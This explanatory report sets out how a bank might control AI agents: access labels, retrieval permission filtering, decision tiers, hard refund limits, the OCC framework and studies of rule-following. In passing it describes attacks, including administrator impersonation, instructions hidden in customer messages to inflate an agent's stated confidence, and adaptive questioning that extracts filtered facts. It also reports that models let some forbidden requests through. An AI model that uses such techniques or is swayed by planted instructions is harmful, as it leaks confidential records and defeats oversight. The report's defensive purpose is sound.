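| Read sanitised supermarket figures | Alder, Crane | Allow | They identify no company |
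| Write a note in Crane's file | Alder, Crane | Refuse | She has read Alder's records |

The last refusal applies even though Crane competes with neither chain, because a colleague who works for both Birch and Crane can read Crane's file. If the note in that file mentioned Alder's plan, he would learn of it without opening an Alder record.

Brewer and Nash argued that Bell and LaPadula's model cannot express this policy. If a manager wants the analyst to cover for a sick colleague, a fixed clearance does not show whether she has already read a rival's file. Sandhu later expressed the policy with labels. A person's clearance rises as she reads, up to one company in each class, while each login session keeps a fixed label. This also relaxes the write rule, because the analyst can write her note in a session labelled "Crane", where no program can read Alder's records. The bank then trusts her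 not to type what she remembers about Alder.

An agent is easier to handle than a person in this respect, because a new session with no stored memory carries nothing over. But Brewer and Nash say the rule must apply to the person, not the program, because otherwise an analyst could open Alder's file with one program and Birch's with another. Running a separate agent for each client therefore creates no barrier if the same analyst instructs both agents or reads both agents' work. Brewer and Nash also prove that a firm needs at least as many people as there are companies in its largest conflict class. If a bank has five rival supermarket chains as clients, it needs five analysts who each stay with one chain. Even with 500 agents, it would still need those five analysts as long as a person reviews what each agent produces.

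The model's classes are a simplification. *Chinese Wall Security Policy Model* notes that a critic, Lin, found a major flaw in the original proof in 1989. Real rivalries also overlap. A supermarket that owns a bank competes with other supermarkets and other banks, but supermarkets and banks do not generally compete with each other, so no single class fits it. A firm would do better to keep a list of rival pairs and check each request against it.

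### Labels that travel with data

Sandhu recommends the pessimistic assumption that information flows from everything a program reads to everything it writes, since nobody knows what a given program does with its inputs. The assumption suits language models well. A model works on each request from a body of text called the context, which consists of its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. Any part of the context can affect any word of the output, and no one can reliably tell afterwards which parts did.

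The output should therefore take the lowest label that dominates the labels of all its inputs, which Sandhu calls their join. A summary of an internal memo and a confidential memo is confidential. A summary of a (confidential, {cards}) file and an (internal, {mortgages}) file gets the label (confidential, {cards, mortgages}), which is stricter than either file's label. If an agent somehow reads both Alder's and Birch's records, the join is a label that the bank gives to nobody, so nobody may read the result.

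By the same reasoning, a human supervisor must be able to read everything the agent read in order to check its proposal against the evidence, so her clearance must dominate the label of the agent's session. Suppose the agent consults a fraud file that the clerk reviewing a refund may not open. Either she approves the refund without seeing part of the evidence, or the agent reveals the file's contents to her in its explanation. To avoid both outcomes, the bank has to keep the file from the agent or give the case to someone with clearance.

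If secrecy labels can only be raised, everything eventually becomes secret. For example, if someone writing a secret report looks up a word in a shared dictionary and the software relabels every open file to match, the dictionary becomes secret too. Starting a new session for each case slows this down. Sometimes an authorised person also has to lower labels by hand, one item at a time.

### Memory

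Many agents keep notes between sessions, and those notes need labels as well. Clearing them after every case would also remove facts that the agent is allowed to use, such as the different name a shop uses for billing.

In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, Liu (2026) tested an alternative for personal assistants that talk to several people. Software labels each remembered item with the people who were present when the agent recorded it. An item enters the model's context only if everyone in the current conversation is on its label. When the agent merges several items into one summary, the summary's label includes only the people who are on every source's label. If the supervisor and a clerk heard one fact, and the supervisor and a compliance officer heard another, only the supervisor may see a note that combines them. When the software can't identify someone in the conversation, it releases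 only public items.

In 10,000 simulated conversation histories, the labelled version put no forbidden items into the context. A version that searched memory by relevance alone put forbidden items into 82% of its contexts. The labelled version also found more of the facts it was allowed to use, because forbidden ones did not take up space in the results. The absence of forbidden items follows from the design, provided that the software identifies people correctly and every route from memory to the model passes through the check. A bank would have to test both conditions on its own systems.

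### Filtering before the search or after it

A bank's documents do not fit into a model's context, so software usually searches them first and passes on only a few passages, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The search ranks passages by relevance, regardless of whether the user is allowed to see them. For example, a colleague's case about the same petrol station is highly relevant to the clerk's dispute, but she is not allowed to see it.

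The bank can check permissions before the search, on the search results before they reach the model, or on the finished answer. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) used 300 documents belonging to three invented departments and made 300 attempts to reach one department's documents from another. Without permission checks, between 98% and 100% of the attempts returned at least one forbidden passage. With checks on the search, none did. The checks also withstood 90 requests that tried to trick the system, for example by posing as an administrator, because the wording of a request does not change the requester's permissions.

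Red Hat employees tested their own design, but any working filter of this kind should reduce leaks to zero. The more useful result is about where to put the filter. When the software searched everything first and removed forbidden passages afterwards, it still leaked nothing, but it missed more of what the user was allowed to see as the collection grew. It found all of the relevant permitted passages in a collection of 100 but only 0.2% of them in a collection of 50,000, because other departments' passages filled the search results and the filter then removed them. A disputes agent with this fault would propose refunds based on too little evidence and give no sign that anything was missing.

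Late checks are also riskier. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting such systems, reports an experiment in which searching first and filtering afterwards exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. Arceo and Narsing's figure was zero, but the two experiments probably count different things, since a forbidden passage can appear in the search results without reaching the user. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates late filtering "insufficient alone" because a single faulty filter would let the passage reach the model. Even a filter that works can leak information indirectly. Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, reconstructed hidden database records from details such as how long a query took.

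Early filtering takes more work to maintain. The usual method stores permissions with each passage, so a policy change can require relabelling much of the collection. Keeping a physically separate collection for each group is stronger, but it duplicates documents, increasingly so as groups overlap. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* combines permissions on each passage, a second filter after the search, and separate storage for the most sensitive class. The invented bank could do the same and store its fraud investigations separately.

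The labels also have to be right. Liu and colleagues report that one defence remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the labels were wrong. They also report that an AI filter that inferred what each role should see did slightly worse than a simple fixed filter. If the bank has accurate records of who may see what, it has little reason to use a model to infer those permissions.

Checking only the finished answer is the weakest option. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that removed any run of eight words matching a protected source. It completely stopped the models from copying passages of 20 tokens (roughly 15 words). An attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the last reply, still recovered 48% of the hidden facts from one model, because the model reworded them. That model was small, but larger models reword text at least as well. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) argues for acting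 earlier because an assistant "cannot disclose a record it was never given". A filter on answers can still catch accidents, such as a card number in a letter.

### Masked fields and separate instances

When an agent needs only part of a record, masking replaces the sensitive fields with stand-ins before the text reaches the model. For example, the disputes agent needs to know that two payments came from the same card, but not the card's number, so software can replace the number with "card A" and keep the key elsewhere.

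*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a system of this kind that checks the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product. Software extracts the fields that the check requires, removes or replaces personal details, and sends the model only the result, not the original documents. About four in five applications went through on the same day, compared with a typical two to three days under the old process. The rest went to human reviewers, partly because some cases depended on information outside the chosen fields. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu are consultants reporting on their own deployment, and they acknowledge that an attacker could still plant an instruction inside a permitted field.

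Masking does not help with an information barrier, because the company's identity is often the information the barrier protects. The bank should instead run a separate instance of the agent for each side, with its own memory, document collection, stored results and logs. The instances can share the underlying model, as Arceo and Narsing point out, because a model has no access to earlier requests unless the surrounding software supplies them again. This holds only if nobody has trained the model on either side's records.

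### Why permissions come too late for training data

Suppose the bank trains a model on ten years of dispute files so that it learns how clerks decide. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, and each file affects many of them, so Mr Khan's dispute is not stored in any one place in the model. An access rule therefore has no file to restrict, although the model may still be able to reproduce the file's contents. Software also cannot trace an answer back to its source files. If the bank later decides that only the fraud team may see certain files, the only dependable way to apply that decision to the model is to retrain it without them.

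Researchers have tried to build permissions into the model itself. *Privacy Conductor* describes Permissioned LLMs, in which engineers train a separate adapter, a small add-on set of weights, for each area of access. Software can then switch on only the adapters that a user is entitled to. The data has to be separated before training, so this approach can't fix a model already trained on all of it together. It might suit a bank with a dozen departments, but is unlikely to suit one that must keep each of a million customers' data separate. Liu and colleagues add that an attacker who obtains an adapter can try to extract the data used to train it.

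*Permit* (2026) adjusts the model's internal representations during text generation based on the user's permissions. The restricted knowledge stays in the weights, so the method has to suppress it every time. A low disclosure rate in tests would therefore show that the model usually withholds the information, but not that unauthorized users can't obtain it.

For now, it is safer to train models on general material and keep customer records in a database, where a firm can change permissions in a second. Deletion still requires some care. Liu and colleagues describe a search index in which the numerical versions of deleted documents remained recoverable until someone rebuilt the index.

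### Inference from permitted facts

Every method so far controls access to records, but a person can also work out a forbidden fact from permitted ones. Suppose an analyst may ask for total borrowing by sector but not for any one client's. She learns from two permitted queries that the bank's five supermarket clients have borrowed $900 million, and that those based outside the north have borrowed $640 million. Alder is the only one based in the north, so it has borrowed $260 million.

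Brewer and Nash set this problem aside by assuming that firms can disguise a client's data well enough. That assumption is less safe with agents. A human analyst could compare room bookings, travel claims and the staff directory to guess that Alder was preparing a takeover, but few would take the trouble. An agent with access to all three can do it in a minute, perhaps while answering an innocent question about who is busy next week.

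The bank has some simple defences. It can refuse to give totals that cover only a few companies, or compare each new question with earlier ones. It can also give a combination of records a stricter label than any of its parts. These defences are incomplete because nobody can list every combination that reveals confidential information.

Computer scientists have an exact standard for keeping information secret, called noninterference. A system meets it if, whatever an uncleared person does, the system's responses and their timing are the same whether or not the secret information exists. Few real systems fully meet this standard, but it is a useful test of any design.

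### The suspicious activity report

A US bank files a suspicious activity report, which is confidential, with the authorities when it suspects money laundering, fraud or another crime. US law forbids the bank to tell the customer that the report exists or to share information that would reveal it. The payments behind the report are ordinary records, which the bank may use and discuss as long as it does not reveal the report.

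Suppose a customer disputes a $4,000 payment to an electronics shop and says someone stole her card details. Two weeks ago the bank filed a report on her because it suspects she buys laptops, disputes the payments and sells the goods. A clerk is allowed to approve a refund of this size.

If the agent can see the report, its draft letter might say that the bank cannot pay while a report is open. A more tactful draft might say that the financial crime team is looking at her account, but this reveals almost as much, and a filter that searches for the words "suspicious activity report" would miss it. Telling the agent to keep the report secret makes a slip less likely but doesn't prevent it. If neither the agent nor the clerk can see the report, the clerk reads a plausible story, finds no evidence against it and pays $4,000 to a suspected fraudster.

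The bank has three ways to deal with this:

| Option | What the clerk learns | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Route the case to a cleared reviewer | Nothing, if the case never enters her queue | Specialist time, and delay that the customer may notice |
| Show the clerk a bare "hold" | That something is wrong | She cannot judge or explain the case, and may guess the reason |
| Clear all clerks to read reports | Everything | Many more people who could leak, and suspicion that clerks may treat as proof |

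A hold can reveal that a customer has a report. Suppose 8 of the day's 1,000 disputes involve such a customer. If the bank places holds only on those 8, every clerk will soon know what a hold means, and a clerk who tells a caller there is "a hold on the account" reveals the report. The bank could add holds for unrelated reasons, such as missing documents or random checks. If it adds 72, a customer with a hold has a 10% chance of having a report. That is still more than twelve times the 0.8% chance for an average dispute, and the extra holds delay 72 other customers.

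Wider clearance gives the clerk the decisive fact, but she, like the agent, must then keep it out of every letter and phone call. The clearance also conflicts with least privilege, since nearly all of her cases involve no report.

Routing costs the least if the numbers are small. At half an hour each, 8 cases take four hours of a specialist's day. None of the bank's existing roles fits, because the compliance officer may not approve refunds and the team supervisor has no clearance for reports. The bank would need a new role, and the process could run as follows:

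1. The agent prepares every dispute without access to reports, and proposes a refund on the ordinary evidence.
2. Software outside the model compares the customer with a list of people named in reports. It sends a match to the cleared reviewer before the case reaches any clerk's queue. It records the match in a log that only compliance staff can read, so that neither the dispute file nor the system administrator's technical log shows it.
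3. The reviewer reads the report and the evidence, but bases the decision on facts that the bank could show the customer. One might be a courier's record that someone signed for the laptop at her address.
4. A new agent session, which has never contained the report, drafts the letter from those facts.
5. Software holds the letters for all disputes above $100 until the next morning, so that the reviewer's extra time does not show.

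The third step is hardest to follow when the ordinary evidence favours the customer. A reviewer who refuses the refund solely because of the report cannot state her reason, and an unexplained refusal is a clue that the report exists. She can investigate further, but card disputes have legal deadlines, and she may have to refund $4,000 to someone the bank suspects in order to keep the report secret. The problem is more acute in credit decisions. As Guda and colleagues explain, US law requires a lender that turns someone down to give reasons that accurately describe the factors it considered. A lender that relied on a secret report could not do so without revealing it.

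The process still does not fully achieve noninterference. A specialist who knows about a report will look harder and find evidence that a clerk would have missed, so customers with reports will lose more of their disputes. A clerk who takes a call from such a customer and cannot open the customer's file may also guess why. The bank can make both signals less reliable by sending the cleared reviewers some randomly chosen ordinary cases. Sending twenty a day would add ten hours of specialist work, and 29% of the reviewers' cases would then involve a report.

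## Decision authority and the tiers of action

What the disputes agent may do with an ordinary case is a separate question from what it may read. At the invented bank, a clerk or supervisor still approves every refund, but someone has suggested letting the agent pay the 700 smallest itself. Whether that is sensible depends on which powers the agent would gain, because "decision authority" covers several, and an agent can safely hold some without the others.

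### Seven powers

For a payment, decision authority consists of the powers to:

- propose: recommend the payment and give reasons;
- prepare: fill in the amount and the account, so that one more step completes it;
- approve: authorise it;
- execute: send the instruction that moves the money;
- veto: stop it before the money moves;
- reverse: get the money back afterwards;
- change the limits: alter who has any of these powers, and up to what amount.

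Approval and veto both let a clerk block a refund, but they differ when she does nothing. If she goes home ill, a refund that needs her approval stays unpaid, while one set to go out at 4 p.m. unless she vetoes it gets paid.

Preparing a payment can affect the outcome almost as much as approving it. If an agent fills in the form for a $2 million transfer, the person who releases the money may read the amount carefully but only skim the account number.

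The power to reverse a payment is also a limited safeguard. A transfer to another bank may become impossible to recover within minutes. Taking back $84 that a customer has already spent can overdraw her account, so a reversal needs its own rules about who may order it.

### A ladder of tiers

A tier combines some of these powers and fixes what a person has to do. This ladder runs from the least authority to the most, followed by the actions that no agent may take:

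| Tier | What the agent may do | What a person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read only | Look up records and answer questions | Uses the answer | A broker's agent searches trades for signs of market abuse |
| 2. Propose | Recommend an action | Decides, and does the work | An insurer's agent suggests a premium for a warehouse |
| 3. Prepare | Set up everything except the final step | Releases it with her own permissions | A treasury agent fills in a $2 million transfer |
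| 4. Execute after approval | Act once a person agrees | Approves each action | The disputes agent pays a $3,000 refund that a clerk has approved |
| 5. Execute unless stopped | Act after a delay | Can veto during the delay | An agent moves spare cash between the bank's own accounts at 4 p.m. |
| 6. Execute within limits | Act at once, below set limits | Watches totals and checks samples later | The disputes agent pays a $60 refund |
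| Prohibited | Nothing | Does it without an agent | Raising a refund limit, deleting log entries, releasing a payment that a sanctions check has stopped |

Each action has its own tier, so one agent can act in several. The disputes agent could be in tier 6 for a $60 refund, tier 4 for a $3,000 refund and tier 1 for access to the customer's payment history. If the bank gave the whole agent one tier, it would have to choose between slowing down small refunds and losing control of large ones.

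Tiers 3 and 4 both require a person's approval, but the agent has permission to move money only in tier 4. In that tier, software blocks each payment until the approval arrives, and if the software fails, the agent can pay without approval. The same failure can't cause a payment in tier 3, because the agent has no permission to make one. Tier 3 is therefore safer for large, infrequent payments, where one more click adds little work.

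Tier 4 is human-in-the-loop, meaning that a person approves an action before it happens. Tiers 5 and 6 are human-on-the-loop only if someone can realistically step in. A $60 refund that takes one second is too fast for anyone to stop, but a supervisor with a live display of the totals and a switch to halt refunds can stop the next hundred.

The last row lists actions that would disable the other controls or that the bank reserves for people. The bank should not give agents a tool for any of them.

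### Choosing the tier

Six criteria bear on where an action belongs:

- Consequence is the harm that a wrong action would do.
- Reversibility is how fully, and how soon, the bank could undo it.
- Customer impact is the effect on the person at the other end. A wrongly refused $90 refund is trivial for the bank but not for someone whose rent is due.
- Data sensitivity depends on what the agent must read or disclose to do the job.
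- Autonomy is how many steps the agent takes before a person looks, and how freely it chooses them.
- Volume is how often the action happens, because one fault can repeat in every case.

A tempting way to combine them is to score each from 1 (low risk) to 5 (high risk) and take the average. Suppose the bank considers letting agents make two kinds of payment without approval:

| Criterion | $84 refund to a customer | $5 million transfer of the bank's money to a new payee |
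|---|---|---|
| Consequence | 1 | 5 |
| Reversibility | 2 | 5 |
| Customer impact | 4 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 3 | 3 |
| Volume | 5 | 1 |
| Average | 3.0 | 2.7 |

One wrong transfer costs as much as 59,000 wrong refunds, yet the average ranks the refund as riskier because the transfer is rare and involves no customer. It is better to let consequence and reversibility set the highest tier an action may have, and to let the other criteria only lower it. The transfer then stays in tier 3 however rare it is. High volume mostly calls for a cap on the total, which approving each $84 refund separately does not provide.

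Matching oversight to risk in this way was one of the most common requests NIST received when it asked for views on securing agents, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Respondents also often asked for least privilege, monitoring that can roll back an agent's actions, and a deterministic policy layer, meaning checks that always give the same result for the same input.

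### The OCC's framework

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises large national banks in the United States, published its own approach on 4 November 2026. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), also known as Bulletin 2026-54, announced a framework for examiners who review how banks use AI. The framework document, numbered 2026-97a (OCC, 2026), uses the term "super intelligence" for AI and cites a recent executive order as the source. The term covers everything that US law already defined as AI, along with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", and does not imply that a system outperforms people. According to a footnote, AI helped to prepare the text, and a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

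The framework's main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. Stricter control may mean less autonomy, more direct human oversight and more independent testing. A bank may classify a use by its potential consequences, by the "transfer of agency" (roughly, how much of the decision passes from people to software) and by the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff to draft documents.

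Sixteen components, such as privacy, testing and internal audit, fall under six pillars. A few belong to more than one.

| Pillar | What it covers | At the invented bank |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actions an agent may carry out | A written list: read card payments, propose refunds, pay the smallest |
| Risk | The consequences if an output or action is wrong | Money lost on false claims, and genuine victims left unpaid |
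| Control | Ways to prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions, including human approval, data governance and cybersecurity | Refund limits outside the model, and a clerk's approval above them |
| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable | The agent's named manager and the compliance officer |
| Resilience | Detecting, containing and recovering from failures while the business keeps running | A switch that stops automatic refunds and sends every case to clerks |
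| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Tests, logs and visits from internal audit |

The framework also illustrates how a bank could define risk tiers and sort its uses of AI into them. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists factors a bank could consider in its assessment. The list includes five of the six criteria above. The sixth, volume, is instead among the factors for deciding how closely people should be involved. The list adds explainability, provenance (where the system came from), the scope of the system's permissions, and its interdependencies with other systems. Interdependencies are easy to overlook. For example, if the bank's fraud software learns from refunds that the disputes agent has paid, a wrong refund also trains that software on a false pattern.

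A bank may assess each use before deployment and again after a material change. The second assessment matters because a use can become riskier even when the agent's model and instructions stay the same. Suppose an agent drafts letters that a clerk reads and sends. A year later, an engineer connects the drafts directly to the email system to save time. This change moves the agent from tier 3 to tier 6.

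Classifying risk by the degree of human oversight can lead to circular reasoning. The bank might rate the disputes agent as low risk because clerks approve every refund, then remove the clerks because the agent is low risk. It can avoid this by first rating the action as if no person were checking it, and then choosing the controls. It can then rate the action again with the controls in place to see how much risk remains. If the bank later wants to remove a control, it should go back to the first rating.

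The framework guides examiners and does not bind banks. Banks do not have to use it for self-assessment or set a separate appetite for AI risk, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners should treat AI as something that changes existing risks, such as operational or credit risk. Under an OCC rule, they will not criticise a bank for "non-compliance" with guidance, though they may cite guidance as examples of safe conduct. They can criticise only a specific practice that could harm the bank or its customers, or break the law. An examiner could therefore fault the invented bank for paying $500,000 in false claims because nobody had capped the total, but not for having six tiers or none.

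The document may carry more weight in practice than its legal status suggests. Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, notes that banks typically comply closely with guidance of this sort. It also partly fills a gap left by the model risk guidance that US regulators issued in April, which excluded generative and agentic AI. The OCC (2026) said at the time that the agencies planned to ask for information on the subject. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, welcomed the end of rules written for older statistical models but objected that nothing had replaced them for AI agents. Banks now know what an examiner may ask about, but they still have to work out the answers themselves, including every dollar limit.

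### Limits for the disputed-payments agent

Suppose the invented bank moves refunds of up to $100 into tier 6. On 700 cases a day, the agent could pay out at most $70,000 without approval, but the likely loss is far smaller. If 2% of those refunds are wrong, the bank loses at most $1,400 a day on 14 cases. It can weigh that loss against the clerks' time.

However, daily payouts could exceed $70,000, because 700 is only the number of small disputes on an ordinary day. Once people learn that the bank pays small claims immediately, more of them may make claims. A gang with 5,000 stolen logins could claim $500,000 in an afternoon without any single claim exceeding the $100 limit.

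Splitting a claim also gets around a per-case limit. Ten refunds of $90 add up to $900, an amount that should go to a clerk. If all ten relate to a single $900 payment, the bank can catch them by basing the tier on the size of the disputed payment rather than the size of the refund. If they relate to ten separate $90 payments, the bank can catch them only by keeping a running total.

The bank therefore needs several limits on automatic refunds, each of which covers a weakness in the one before:

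| Limit | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| $100 per disputed payment | One large mistaken refund | Ten claims of $90 from one customer |
| $200 per customer in any 30 days | The third of those claims, which would bring the total to $270 | 500 customers who claim $180 each, or $90,000 altogether |
| $40,000 per agent in any 24 hours | $50,000 of that $90,000 | A second agent with its own $40,000 |
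| $60,000 for all agents in any 24 hours | $20,000 of the two agents' combined $80,000 | Fraud small enough to stay under every limit |

With these limits, the agent automatically pays $180 to the customer with ten claims, and the other eight claims go to a clerk. The clerk should see all ten, because the pattern is the best evidence of fraud. Customers who reach a limit should get a quick answer from a person rather than an automatic refusal, since someone whose card a thief has used five times for $60 each would also exceed $200.

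A cap is most useful when it is close to normal activity. If small refunds average $45 and the agent pays about $31,500 on an ordinary day, a $40,000 cap leaves room for a busy one. A $1 million cap would almost never interrupt anyone, but it would also allow nearly $1 million in losses. The tighter cap will sometimes stop legitimate refunds, for example after criminals steal card numbers from a large shop. The bank should decide in advance who may raise the cap on such a day and for how long.

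How the software counts payments matters as much as the limits themselves. If the daily total resets at midnight, the agent can pay $40,000 just before and another $40,000 just after, so the limit in the table applies to any 24-hour period. Copies of the agent running at the same time can also exceed a limit. Suppose a customer has already received $90 and two copies each handle a further $90 claim. Each copy looks up the total, finds that its refund would bring it to $180, and pays, so the customer receives $270. To prevent this, the payment software should check the total and reserve the money in a single step that no other request can interrupt.

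### When the risk estimate is wrong

The size of a refund is a crude measure of its risk. Suppose a customer disputes a $95 payment to a bookshop and asks for the refund to go to a new account, a day after someone changed her phone number. A thief may have taken over her login and be testing whether the bank pays before trying for more. A rule based only on the amount would send this case to tier 6, where the bank pays without anyone reading the file.

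The bank could add fixed triggers for signs like these, so that any refund to a new account, or soon after a change of contact details, goes to a clerk. It could also have software estimate the risk of each case from many signs at once. The software can find combinations that nobody thought to write down, but its mistakes are hard to notice. A clerk might catch a wrong refund that the agent proposes in tier 4, but she never sees a case that the software wrongly puts in tier 6.

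Suppose 50 of the day's 1,000 cases are dangerous and the estimate identifies 90% of them. The other 5 may go through without a human check. The bank may also be wrong about the 90%, because it learns of a missed case mainly when someone complains, and a thief who receives a refund has no reason to complain.

Checking a random sample of automatic refunds gives the bank evidence that does not depend on the estimate. If clerks review 35 of the 700 each day and 14 of the 700 are wrong, the sample has about an even chance of including at least one of them. Within a week the bank would probably know it had a problem. Sampling works badly for rare disasters, because a single dangerous case among the 700 has only a 5% chance of being in that day's sample. Morrison Foerster's summary of the framework similarly distinguishes monitoring average performance from monitoring infrequent events that could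 cause serious harm.

### Fixed triggers and stated confidence

A bank could instead have the agent rate its confidence in each proposed action. The agent might attach "95% confident" to a refund, and software could pay any refund rated above 90%. This is attractive because the agent has read the whole file, while a fixed trigger checks only a few fields. A refund for a clear $4,000 duplicate charge could go through at once, and a puzzling $60 claim could go to a clerk.

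The agent's stated confidence is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that the agent is right in about 95% of the cases where it states 95%. The bank can test this on old disputes with known outcomes. Calibration is an average across cases, so even a well-calibrated agent can be consistently wrong about one kind of case. Suppose it states at least 95% on 600 small cases and is right on 98% of them, which leaves 12 wrong refunds. If all 12 involve the same kind of forged receipt, a gang that discovers this can send 200 such receipts the next day, and the agent will wrongly refund them with the same high confidence.

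Stated confidence is also text the model produces, so anything that distorts the model's assessment of a case can distort its stated confidence too. A forged receipt that the agent accepts as real raises both the chance of a refund and the stated confidence. A customer's message could also contain a hidden instruction to report high confidence. A new version of the model may use the confidence scale differently.

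A fixed trigger has none of these weaknesses as long as its inputs come from records that the agent cannot change. But it does not respond to anything its designers left out, and people who learn the threshold can stay just below it.

The safest approach uses the agent's reported confidence only to add human review to what the fixed triggers require. The triggers determine which refunds are eligible for automatic payment, and a clerk also reviews eligible refunds when the agent reports low confidence. If the agent reports less than 90% confidence on 40 of the 700 small refunds, people approve 340 refunds a day instead of 300. If the agent is confident but wrong, it can do no more damage than the fixed limits allow. The $4,000 duplicate charge takes somewhat longer to refund, but a clerk can settle an obvious case quickly.

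### Hard limits in securities trading

Stockbrokers faced the same problem before language models existed, because trading programs could send thousands of orders before anyone noticed a fault. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give their customers access to one. They must have controls that are reasonably designed to:

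- block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset total for credit or capital;
- block orders whose price or size is out of bounds, judged one at a time or over a short period;
- block orders that appear to be duplicates.

These checks must run before the order reaches the market. Like the bank's limits, they cap each transaction and the total, and guard against repetition. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over the checks, so it cannot simply rely on a customer's promise to trade carefully. By the same principle, a bank that buys its agent should keep the refund limits on its own systems. The broker must also review the checks regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

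The SEC first enforced the rule in October 2013, against Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares. According to the SEC's order, Knight had installed new code on the servers that divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no one checked the work. The new code reused a signal that had once switched on a function Knight had stopped using years earlier but never deleted. When trading opened on 1 August 2012, the signal started the old function on the server the technician had missed.

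That function was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares to fill the customer's order. But in 2005, Knight had moved the code that counted the shares and had not retested the function. Without a running total, the server kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades within about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

Knight's staff had a chance to intervene before the market opened, when its systems sent them 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not act on them. Once the losses began, staff tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, which started the old function on those servers too. An immediate halt would have been safer than an untested repair.

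Knight also had a $2 million position limit on the account that collected the unintended trades, but it had not connected that limit to any software that could block orders. The firm built up about $3.5 billion in long positions and $3.15 billion in short positions, together more than 3,000 times the limit. Knight paid a $12 million penalty to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

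The comparison with AI agents is close for refunds but weaker for actions that have no dollar amount. Every order has a price and a size, so software can add them up, and it can do the same with refunds. If a fault made the disputes agent pay $100 every second, the bank would lose $270,000 in 45 minutes. The $40,000 cap would stop the losses in under seven minutes, even if no one was watching. A misleading letter to a customer or a disclosed secret has no amount to count, so a bank has to control those mainly through what the agent can read and who approves its messages.

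The market access rule was already in force when Knight failed, and Knight had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced that limit. Before launch, the invented bank can test its own limit by sending dummy refunds through its payment software and confirming that the software blocks the one that would take the total past $40,000.

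## Whether technical limits on agents hold

A bank repeats Knight's mistake if it writes an AI agent's limit only into the model's instructions. The model will probably follow the instructions in a demonstration and on most working days, but if it requests a $900 refund that exceeds the limit, only a policy check can block the payment.

### One refund through the check

Suppose the invented bank has moved small refunds into tier 6, and the agent requests the $84 refund for the petrol station payment. The customer has already received a $60 refund this month. Software between the model and the payment system works through six steps:

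| Step | What the software does | Result for the $84 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Verifies which agent sent the request, and for whom | The disputes agent, on a case the customer opened |
| Permission | Compares the request with the agent's role and the open case | The role allows small refunds, and the card matches the case |
| Amount | Compares the disputed payment with the $100 limit | $84, within the limit |
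| Cumulative total | Adds the refund to earlier ones | $144 of the customer's $200, $31,084 of the agent's $40,000, $52,084 of the $60,000 for all agents |
| Required approval | Looks for fixed triggers, such as a new account | No trigger, so no clerk needs to approve |
| Log entry | Records the request and the result of every step | Entry written, then the money moves |

The software refuses any request that fails the identity or permission step. If a request fails one of the next three steps, it goes to a clerk. If the customer had already received $130 this month, the new total would be $214 and a clerk would decide.

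The reference design by Guda and colleagues writes one log entry before a tool runs and another after it finishes. If the system crashes in between, staff can see from the unmatched first entry that a payment may have gone out. Without that entry, someone might run a refund again and pay it twice.

The customer's message is not an input to any step, so no wording in it can raise a limit.

But the check doesn't test the agent's reason for paying. All six steps would give the same results if the customer had bought the petrol herself and was lying, or if the agent had confused two shops with similar names. The bank can test part of that reason. If the agent cites a purchase made 300 miles away ten minutes earlier, software can confirm that the purchase is in the card records, but not whether it was made by a thief or by the customer's husband using her second card.

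### How well models follow written rules

External checks would be less necessary if models reliably obeyed rules in their instructions. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using questions about 233 databases. Each database had four roles, ranging from full access to access to only a few harmless tables. A model was given a question, a role and the role's permissions, and had to write a database query if the role allowed one or reply "Access Denied" if it did not.

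They compared this single-step design with one that used two models. The first wrote a query without seeing the permissions, and the second decided whether the role allowed it. The table gives the share of forbidden requests that each design refused, on the two collections of databases (called Spider and BIRD), when the instructions contained no worked examples:

| Model | Spider, one step | Spider, separate checker | BIRD, one step | BIRD, separate checker |
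|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 86% | 76% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a small version) | 92% | 87% | 94% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 88% | 83% | 93% |
| Mistral 7B | 56% | 84% | 61% | 87% |

A separate checker usually helped, but even in the best result, about one forbidden request in twenty got through. The models also refused people who had a right to an answer. These mistakes made up 35% of GPT-4o-mini's refusals on BIRD in the one-step design. Longer and more complicated policies made every design less reliable.

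Rules that interact seem to be especially hard for models to follow. *OrgAccess* (Sanyal, Maharana and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from 40 types of permission found in organisations. Klisura and colleagues cite it as evidence that even GPT-4.1, a strong model at the time, struggled when several rules applied at once.

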